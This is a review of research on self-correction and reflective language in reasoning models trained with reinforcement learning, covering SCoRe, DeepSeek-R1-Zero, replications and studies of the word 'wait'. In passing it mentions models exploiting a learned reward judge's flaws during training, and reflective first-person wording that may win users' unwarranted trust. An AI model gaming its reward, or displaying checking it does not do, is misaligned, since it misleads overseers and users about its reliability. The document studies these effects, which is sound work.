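On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe was 4.4 points more accurate on its second attempts than on its first. Kumar and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 15.6 points, because the original model's second attempts were 11.2 points less accurate than its first. Almost all of the improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

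In one problem, the trained model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder of 8 divided by 7, before multiplying. This gave an easier product, 24, and the correct answer, 3. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the model tended to write out more steps when it redid a calculation.

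The programming results show more actual correction. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. The original model improved from 53.7% to 56.7% between attempts, and the SCoRe model from 52.4% to 64.6%. The share of tasks that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share that went from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. First attempts were no better than before, so the higher final score came from revision. But HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the 12.2-point gain is 20 tasks.

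Removing Stage I cut the gain from revision on MATH from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus instead cut it to 2.6. Each difference is only about ten problems out of 500, which is modest evidence that either part matters. There is stronger evidence that a model needs to practise revision as well as solving problems. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained with ordinary single-attempt rewards scored 61.8% on its first attempt, higher than SCoRe, but dropped to 59.4% when it revised.

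Self-correction with SCoRe also outperformed majority voting with the same number of solutions, a comparison that most prompted methods had failed. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent attempts added 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting added 10.5. Further revisions raised accuracy slightly before it levelled off, perhaps because SCoRe trained the model for only two attempts.

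### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A model trained with SCoRe revises its answer when instructed to, whereas OpenAI's o1-preview, released the same month, reconsidered its work without being asked. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to recognise and correct its mistakes, and to try another approach when one was not working. It published sample chains of thought but did not describe the reward or count the corrected mistakes. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had rewarded correction explicitly or whether o1 had learned it as a side effect of other training.

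DeepSeek was much more open about its own models. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero, which was trained with zero-RL. This method applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The template did not mention checking or reflection, because DeepSeek wanted to see what developed without such hints.

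The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward checked whether the final answer matched the key or, for programming problems, whether the code passed its tests. The format reward checked whether the model used the tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a judge's flaws. It also left out mathematical proofs, because it had no reliable way to grade them automatically. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, and the program compared the rewards within each group of 16.

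On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scores about 38%. Most of the later progress was on difficult problems. On MATH, the model soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest of five levels, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from around 55% to 90% over the full run.

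Responses grew steadily from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. Later, at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which caused a sharp jump in both length and accuracy.

### The "aha moment" and the word counts

DeepSeek illustrated the change with a passage from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges and squares again to get an equation with an x⁴ term. Then it writes: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It follows this with a plan to re-evaluate the problem step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

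This passage became the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning could produce self-reflection, but it doesn't show the model correcting anything. DeepSeek omitted some lines when it printed the passage. The algebra shown before the interruption is correct, and the model then begins by repeating the same first step. It may have gone on to find something useful, such as that squaring can introduce false solutions, but the excerpt ends before the answer, so readers can't tell.

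The DeepSeek-AI team gave figures in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Three people proposed words that suggest reflection and merged them into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The number of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. But the model hardly used "wait" at first, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000.

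The rise in the ten-word total is weak evidence of more reflection. Longer responses contain more of every word, and R1-Zero's responses may have grown by as large a factor as the count did. "But" and "however" are also common in text that contains no reflection. Length alone is less likely to explain the rise of "wait", because the word was nearly absent at first. However, its use rose most steeply around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so it is hard to tell whether the model had become more inclined to reflect or had more room to write.

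### R1 also learned from examples

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from the same base model and trained R1, the model that the public used, in several stages.

DeepSeek began by collecting thousands of R1-Zero's chains of thought that reached right answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred examples that included reflection and verification, and it had them written in the first person because users find that more engaging. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning with an additional reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then used the model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples with right answers, added about 200,000 examples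 of other kinds, and fine-tuned on all of them. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, partly with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, close to R1-Zero's 77.9%. During R1's training, the first fine-tuning on initial examples lowered accuracy to 59.0%, and the reinforcement learning stage that followed raised it to 74.0%.

R1's reflective style is therefore partly the result of deliberate editing. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, while R1 often writes "I". DeepSeek warned that such patterns "may elicit unwarranted trust from users" and that they mostly reflect its engineers' choices, not human-like intelligence. Only R1-Zero can show what rewarding correct answers produces by itself, though its base model had already been trained on a great deal of reasoning text. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model's training data included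 many web pages with answers by OpenAI's models.

To test whether that exposure was essential, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. This makes it unlikely that the method depends on copying o1's chains of thought. But DeepSeek reported only accuracy for this model, so we can't tell whether its reflection also increased.

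### Replications with other base models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to ten smaller base models. They trained each model on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no format reward. Because they considered keywords only weakly related to actual reflection, they had GPT-4o read the responses and mark four behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working through cases one by one. The table gives average accuracy on a set of mathematics tests for six of the models.

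| Base model | Before | After | Gain | Checking behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 | Rose from almost 0% to about 50% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 | Rose three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 | Rose three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 | Common from the start, little change |
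| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 | Common from the start, little change |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 | Rare throughout |

Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model check its work often when it rarely did before. In one response after training, the model substitutes its solution back into the original expression, finds that the solution fails a condition, tries another possibility and reaches the right answer. This is a complete correction, unlike DeepSeek's passage about the square roots.

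The rest of the table weakens the link between checking and accuracy. The three models that began to check more gained between 11.4 and 22.0 points, and the three that didn't gained between 13.3 and 16.0. Qwen-2.5-32B already checked its work often, so it might have learned to check more effectively without checking more often. That explanation doesn't fit Mistral-7B-v0.1, which hardly checked its work. Its longer responses included incoherent text in several languages. Part of its gain may have come from learning to follow instructions and to stop after answering, which base models often fail to do.

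In *SRPO* (2025), the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou reproduced DeepSeek's result on Qwen2.5-32B. Their model reached 50.0% accuracy on AIME, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's own zero-RL version of the same base model, and needed about a tenth of the training steps. The team used rewards much like DeepSeek's, with partial credit for partly right answers and a small penalty for mixing languages.

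The subject matter of the training problems affected how much checking developed. When trained only on mathematics, the model began to check its steps and re-examine earlier work, and it carried some of its step-by-step approach over to programming. When trained only on programming, it improved on programming tests but kept giving short, direct answers with little visible reasoning. When the two were mixed from the start, its reasoning was inconsistent and it scored 40.5% on the AIME, compared with 44.3% when it began with mathematics and programming was added later. The descriptions of reasoning in this comparison come from selected examples, but they still show that the same type of reward can raise accuracy with or without more checking, depending on the task.

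### Accuracy and reflection rose together

These experiments indicate that rewarding right answers can greatly increase the amount of reflective text, even when reflection itself isn't rewarded. They don't show that the reflection caused the improvement in accuracy, because none of the developers compared the same trained model with and without reflection.

Other explanations fit the same curves and would also raise the count of "wait". The model might solve problems better because it writes out more intermediate steps, with the "wait" passages as a by-product of longer work. Or it might have become better at first attempts and kept harmless reflections, since training rarely removes a useless check from a solution that ends correctly. SCoRe's early failure makes this second explanation a serious possibility. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, their model learned to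 get the first attempt right and then repeat it. R1-Zero could have done much the same inside a single chain of thought by solving the problem and adding a check that changes nothing.

In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek argued that R1's reflection mattered by comparing the model with GPT-4o, which doesn't normally backtrack. Majority voting among 64 responses raised GPT-4o's AIME accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below R1's 79.8%. On a wider set of competition problems, GPT-4o gained little from majority voting among 16 responses, even though these used more tokens in total than R1 did. DeepSeek attributed the gap to GPT-4o's inability to backtrack or correct itself. The comparison shows that R1's advantage doesn't come merely from generating more text, but it can't isolate the effect of self-correction because the two models differ in their base models and in all their training.

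Kumar and colleagues' measurements are more informative on this question, although their models were weaker. They recorded the answer before and after each revision, so they could count both errors corrected and correct answers lost. Doing the same for a long chain of thought requires identifying each provisional answer in it, which the early reports on R1-Zero did not do.

### Learning when to revise

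R1-Zero's reflection has not been shown to be useful, but there is still a theoretical question of how such a simple reward could teach a model to check its work. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's behavior into two repeated actions, sampling a candidate answer with its reasoning and then deciding whether to stop or try again. The division is a tool for analysis and doesn't imply that the model has separate parts, since a single network performs both actions.

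The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of all its samples and decisions. The logarithm of this product is a sum, so a training update splits into a part for sampling and a part for deciding. Outcome-based reinforcement learning multiplies both parts by the same advantage, which Zhao and colleagues call balanced attribution. If the model calculates 7 × 8 as 54, decides to try again, gets 56 and stops, the reward makes both retrying and stopping more likely in similar circumstances.

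Their worked version of this example also shows a drawback. The wrong answer, 54, gets the same credit as the right one because it belongs to a successful response. With the probabilities they chose, rewarding this response makes the model more likely to try again but slightly less likely to get the first answer right. Other responses in the group, such as those that give 56 immediately, would have the opposite effect.

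Fine-tuning gives a different signal because it raises the probability of every token in an example, whether or not that token helped produce a right answer. A solution may take hundreds of tokens and the decision to retry only one, so most of the signal comes from the solution text. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, the signal for each decision also depends on the probabilities the language model already assigns to later text, not just on the outcome. A language model can therefore learn to write as if it were correcting a mistake without learning when to make a correction.

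The theory's third element is the KL penalty, which many versions of reinforcement learning use to keep a model close to its starting point. The penalty adds up over tokens, so it restrains changes to long solutions much more than changes to brief decisions. According to Zhao and colleagues, this lets the decision improve while sampling stays near its starting point. The penalty can't be essential, because the *SRPO* team removed it and its model still began to re-examine its work.

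### A test on multiplication

Zhao and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit ones. One version learned from 20,000 worked solutions without retries, another from solutions that included errors and corrections, and a third by reinforcement learning. Each then multiplied three-digit numbers by numbers of three to nine digits, with 100 problems for each size. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the seven sizes.

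| Training | 3 × 3 digits | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Imitation, no retries | 75 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Imitation, with corrections | 96 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 34 |

Imitating corrections worked as well as reinforcement learning on numbers of up to five digits, but its performance fell sharply on longer ones. To find out why, the researchers identified decisions to retry by phrases such as "let me recompute" and estimated how often each model retried after right and wrong answers.

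They combined these rates in a formula, where p, h and f are again the accuracy of one attempt, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In each round, the model stops on a right answer with probability p(1 − f) and on a wrong one with probability (1 − p)(1 − h), and otherwise it tries again. The final accuracy is the share of stops that are right:

accuracy = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

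If one attempt in five is right and the model rejects half its wrong answers but none of its right ones, accuracy rises from 20% to 33%. Under this formula, checking helps whenever h is greater than f, however strong the solver is, because a strong solver that discards a right answer will probably find it again. The formula assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as any other. In practice, the model may well repeat the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer, which would make retries less useful than the formula implies.

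Both models nearly always kept their correct answers. On the longer multiplications, the reinforcement learning model still rejected about 40–60% of its wrong answers, while the imitation model's rejection rate for wrong answers fell towards zero. This matches the theory's prediction, and it is better evidence of real checking than a count of reflective words, because the decision to retry depended on whether the answer was wrong.

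Zhao and colleagues' own formula suggests that reinforcement learning coped with longer numbers mainly through better multiplication, with checking making a smaller but useful contribution. They conclude instead that better decisions were the main reason. For seven-digit numbers, an accuracy of 72% with a hit rate of 50% and no false alarms implies that about 56% of the model's attempts were right to begin with. Even a hit rate of 70% would imply 44%. The imitation model hardly ever rejected a wrong answer at this size, so its score of 4% is close to its accuracy on single attempts, which is far below either estimate.

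The experiment covers one small model and one kind of problem, and the theory leaves out the limits that practical algorithms place on the size of each update. The theory also gives little indication of how far imitation can raise overall accuracy. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, the model scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% after reinforcement learning alone. Those scores measure only final answers, so the fine-tuned model may have learned to reason well on the first attempt without learning when to revise.

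## Where reflective language comes from

Zhao and colleagues' theory explains how a reward for right answers could teach a model when to revise, but it assumes that the model already revises sometimes, because the reward can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's reflection as a behaviour that emerged during reinforcement learning, and several groups have since looked for it in models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

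The origin of reflective language affects how much trust it deserves. A model that learned "wait" from text can write it where people usually do, whether or not anything is wrong. If the word became more common during training because it led to right answers, its use has at least some connection to correctness.

### DeepSeek's base model already wrote "wait"

Early doubts about the "aha moment" came from replications that used smaller base models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, using DeepSeek's own template. In one response, the model wrote "Aha!" when it found a useful trigonometric identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction suggests that the model learned this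 style from informal writing on the web.

Liu and colleagues measured reflection by searching responses for 15 specific terms, such as "recheck" and "think again", and by having GPT-4o-mini read the responses. They left out "wait" because it too often appeared where nothing was being reconsidered. Both methods still made mistakes. The keyword search flagged a response that used "check again" only while trying one number after another, and GPT-4o-mini labelled another response as reflective when it had only moved on to the next candidate. The researchers therefore counted reflection only where the two methods agreed. Nearly all of the six base models they tested showed some reflection. But they counted a question if any of eight responses to it was reflective, so reflection was rarer in individual responses than the totals suggest.

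R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning did make reflection more frequent. To test whether reflection helped, Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without, so the presence of reflection is a poor sign that an answer is right. Reflection may still have helped, because a model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is going badly, in which case the reflective responses started at a disadvantage.

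Liu and colleagues also questioned whether longer responses show deeper thought. GRPO, as DeepSeek defined it, divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length. Each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer. This favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the right ones. When the researchers removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, a small Qwen model's wrong answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. The bias probably doesn't explain most of the growth in R1-Zero's response length, though, because R1-Zero's right answers were about eight times as long as the base model's, and the bias favours short right answers.

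### Recovery from errors during pretraining

Researchers at the company Essential AI looked further back, at models still in pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) used 40 checkpoints, or saved copies, of the open OLMo-2 models, which have 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. The researchers took correct solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, and introduced errors that led to a wrong answer. They then added "Wait," and had the OLMo-2 model continue. After only 198 billion tokens of pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued one solution with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

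The model recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of six problem sets and 40 checkpoints. This was easy to achieve because each set contained hundreds or thousands of problems and any right answer counted as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the error. The better evidence is that accuracy after a planted error rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76.

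The researchers repeated the test with the models' own wrong solutions, using only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. The models corrected at least one of these in 154 of the 240 combinations. With more pretraining, they acknowledged errors more often (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88 across the six sets), but the correlation with correct answers was much less consistent (0.09 to 0.69). The models may have been getting better at recognising their mistakes before they could repair them, or they may only have been getting better at predicting what people write after "Wait,". The test can't distinguish these explanations because every solution in it was wrong, so false alarms couldn't be measured.

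On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, later pretraining checkpoints recovered from errors more often than earlier ones, even with nothing added after the error. Adding "Wait, I made a mistake" raised accuracy much further, and adding only "Wait," raised it by less. When the model acknowledged an error after "Wait," alone, accuracy was about as high as with the full sentence; otherwise, it was about the same as with nothing added. The benefit of "Wait," therefore depended on whether it led the model to acknowledge the error, which happened more often as pretraining progressed.

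### Why Qwen learned more than Llama

These studies show that some reflection exists before reinforcement learning, but they don't show that it affects what the training achieves. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with two base models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They gave both models identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game before training. Afterward, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

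Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for four behaviours in the responses:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- setting subgoals;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. Even the far larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular behaviours Llama lacked, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. Fine-tuning on empty chains of thought, or on meaningless filler of the same length, left it at roughly 30–35%, so extra tokens alone were not enough.

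The most informative version used only solutions that showed the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as it had with correct solutions. A failed solution can still show how to try a combination, see that the total is too high and try another. Llama seems to have needed that method of searching, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the searches that succeeded.

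When Llama had already learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. But when Llama had learned only backtracking and one of the two reduced behaviours, it kept using that behaviour after training. Whether a behaviour lasts therefore depends partly on which others the model has learned.

To test whether ordinary text could have the same effect as these tailored examples, the researchers searched 200,000 mathematical web documents and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent. They then built one collection of documents that showed the four behaviours and another that mostly lacked them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both in the same format, and each rewritten collection contained 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen's improvement after further pretraining on the first collection, but improved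 little after the second. This is good evidence that pretraining text can determine how much a model later gains from the same reward.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's average on five mathematics tests by 3.5 points. The gain was 8.8 points when the model first received extra pretraining on mathematical text, and 20.6 points when that pretraining also included question-answer pairs. They didn't measure whether reflection was responsible.

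Countdown suits these behaviours unusually well, because it rewards trial and error and each attempt is easy to check. Every set of behavioural examples also included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show what verification can do alone. Zeng and colleagues' Mistral-7B improved on broader mathematics while hardly ever checking its work. Gandhi and colleagues' results therefore support the narrower claim that a model needs some of these habits to use longer responses well on problems that require search.

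### Tracing one word through training

Results from judges such as GPT-4o-mini depend on what is classed as verification, but a program can count a specific word directly. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through the training histories of open models. They had 120 models solve mathematics problems, mostly from MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 MATH problems, and counted uses of the word per 1,000 tokens. They treated a rate below 0.05, or one use in 20,000 tokens, as near absence. The table groups the models by training.

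| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL on a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on chains of thought, base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that has the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that has the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed nearly absent. Other openings such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it.

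Two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B show the contrast clearly. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained only with reinforcement learning, reached 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. The model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on its 800,000 examples reached 89.5% and wrote the word 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, or about 7,800 times in the same amount of text. A model can therefore do about as well on these problems while almost never writing "wait".

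The exception among the 18 was General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B. The base model used "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model used it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The word stayed below the threshold in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained with the same method. Kou and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's pretraining, which included extra reasoning and synthetic text, had given the smaller model a latent tendency to use the word. They couldn't check this because Alibaba doesn't say in its description whether that text included chains of thought from reasoning models.

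OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, allowed a more direct test because its developers had published checkpoints from each stage. Throughout pretraining, its 7-billion-parameter version used "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 in mid-training, when the model continued pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text that included chains of thought. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.7% in the same stage. Because mid-training changed many things at once, these results show when the word became common but not which documents were responsible. Human annotators judged only 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 before it.

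### Reinforcement learning can multiply the word or erase it

Reinforcement learning can make the word much more common in a model that already uses it. OLMo-3's developers also released a version trained by zero-RL, in which the rate rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. The number of uses rose from 10 to 36 on one problem that the model solved both before and after training, in responses of similar length. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the trained model also wrote sentences such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

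Training doesn't always raise the rate. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO and no KL penalty, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting level. In the developers' run, it had risen to 1.58 times its starting level by the same step. The two recipes differ in several ways, and the researchers didn't establish which difference mattered.

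They also tried adding "wait" to a model that did not use it, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model began to use the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not use the word once in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The word may have disappeared because training favoured shorter responses, as nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the token limit and earned nothing. But it also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens, although the share of responses that hit the limit fell only from 23.3% to 18.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove a reflective habit as well as preserve one. The result may not apply to useful checks, because "Wait," only opened a sentence in these examples. In parallel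 experiments, the researchers could delete it or replace it with "Next," without changing the rest of the solution.

### A planted-error test with false alarms

Counting a word can't show whether it appears in the right places. Kou and colleagues therefore built a test that, unlike Essential AI's, measures false alarms. For each problem, they prepared the opening steps of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and a program recorded whether it wrote a revision marker, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", within the next two sentences. Markers counted as hits after the error and as false alarms after the correct steps.

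A model could raise its hit rate simply by writing "wait" more often everywhere. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception, separates that change from a real improvement. It first converts each rate into a z-score, the corresponding position on a bell curve in standard deviations. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, a rate of 84% about 1, and a rate of 16% about −1. Two quantities follow:

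d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker distinguishes errors from correct steps. It is zero when the marker is equally common after both. The threshold, c, is lower when the marker appears more readily. If training only made a model say "wait" more readily, c would fall and d′ would stay the same.

The table gives the results for OLMo-3 before and after zero-RL. The hit rates for any marker are calculated from the other figures.

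| Marker | Stage | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Before | 57 | 34.7 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any | After | 78 | 37.8 | 1.09 | −0.24 |
| "Wait" alone | Before | 47.1 | 19.9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait" alone | After | 73.7 | 25.4 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

For "wait" alone after training, the z-scores are about 0.63 and −0.66, and their difference is the d′ of 1.29. OLMo-3 already used the word before reinforcement learning, but training made it a better signal of errors. The markers appeared more readily and also separated errors from correct steps considerably better. Kou and colleagues predicted before the experiment that the markers would lose their connection to errors as they became more common, but the result contradicted this prediction.

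How useful "wait" is as a sign of an error depends on how common errors are. If one step in ten is wrong, then at the measured rates 21% of the model's uses of "wait" would follow an error before training and 24% after it, so about three quarters would still be false alarms. The absence of "wait" would become more informative, because the chance that a step is wrong when no "wait" follows would fall from 6.8% to 3.8%.

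The improvement may have little to do with learning to reflect. The same training raised OLMo-3's MATH-500 accuracy from about 52% to 85%, and a model that is better at arithmetic should detect more arithmetic errors. The test also uses planted errors rather than the model's own, and it stops at the marker, so it doesn't show whether the model goes on to fix the error.

The gain was also smaller, or absent, in models that had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 Think, d′ for any marker rose from 0.82 to 1.02. In the 32-billion-parameter version it fell from 0.97 to 0.86, a change within the margin of error. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference between these models and the zero-RL models could be partly due to chance.

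### Checking without "wait"

The models in the 17 runs where "wait" was nearly absent may still have checked their work. One of them was Zeng and colleagues' Mistral-Small-24B, which by their measure checked its work far more often after training. Kou and colleagues found seven instances of "wait" in 1.5 million tokens of its output. The few genuine uses all came after the final answer, so any checking in its reasoning used other words. The word count therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning never introduces reflection.

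Other observations also show a difference between reflective behaviour and the words that usually accompany it. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until it found the answer. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a replication of DeepSeek's method in which the model corrected itself without any conversational wording. In the paper's comparison with ordinary instruction-tuned models, models fine-tuned on R1's output often began sentences with "Wait" or "Hmm" and used "I" more than "we". DeepSeek had chosen that first-person style for R1's training examples, so its appearance in models that copied R1 is little evidence that they check more.

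Measuring the behaviour directly requires a judge, and judges can disagree about whether it is increasing or decreasing. Kou and colleagues had ten annotators with PhD-level training label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, without knowing which training stage each came from. Once the sample was weighted, the panel's labels implied that the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% before reinforcement learning to 15.9% late in the run. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the share instead fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it rose from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the human figures.

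Sixty sentences is a small sample, and the margin of error on the 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The judge that failed was also much weaker than GPT-4o, which Zeng and colleagues used. Still, its labels put the trend in the wrong direction even though they agreed moderately well with the panel's on individual sentences. Claims that a behaviour rose or fell during training need human labels from the start and end of the run.

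### Amplified or created

Many researchers now hold that outcome-based reinforcement learning amplifies reflection that a model already had. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion from earlier work, including studies by Liu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues. The evidence is strong for the word "wait" in the models that Kou and colleagues studied, but weaker for a general rule, because their reinforcement learning results only cover models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained on English mathematics. They cite *Ring-Zero* (2026), which reports that self-verification emerged during zero-RL at the trillion-parameter scale but didn't establish how often the base model already used the relevant words.

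For a single word, the two descriptions differ less than they seem to. At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 512 responses. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, a word with a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens would appear about five times per step, although Kou and colleagues would classify it as near absent. That is enough for the reward to reinforce the word if responses containing it tend to be right. DeepSeek's observation that R1-Zero hardly used "wait" at first is therefore compatible with Liu and colleagues' discovery of the word in its base model. Someone who saw only the trained model could easily conclude that training had introduced the word, when it had only made the word far more common.

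The distinction matters more for the ability to notice errors. OLMo-3's markers already carried some information about errors before reinforcement learning, with a d′ of 0.57, and training nearly doubled that figure. Calling this change "amplification" is misleading if it suggests only that the model did the same thing more often. Researchers don't yet know whether R1-Zero improved in the same way, but they could test this because DeepSeek has released both that model and its base.

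## How often reflection changes or corrects an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reflection improves answers by following each provisional answer through the chains of thought of eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. It concluded that reflection mostly confirms the answer a model already has. Later studies found much the same, and some call the checking superficial. The counts of how often answers change are mostly sound, but they can't establish that the checking is superficial.

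### Following an answer through the chain of thought

Each model wrote 3,427 responses to problems from five mathematics tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (an easier US competition), OlympiadBench and MATH-500. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the chains of thought line by line and marked every place where the model being tested reached an answer, even in passing. A program then compared each answer with the answer key. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 extracted answers they checked.

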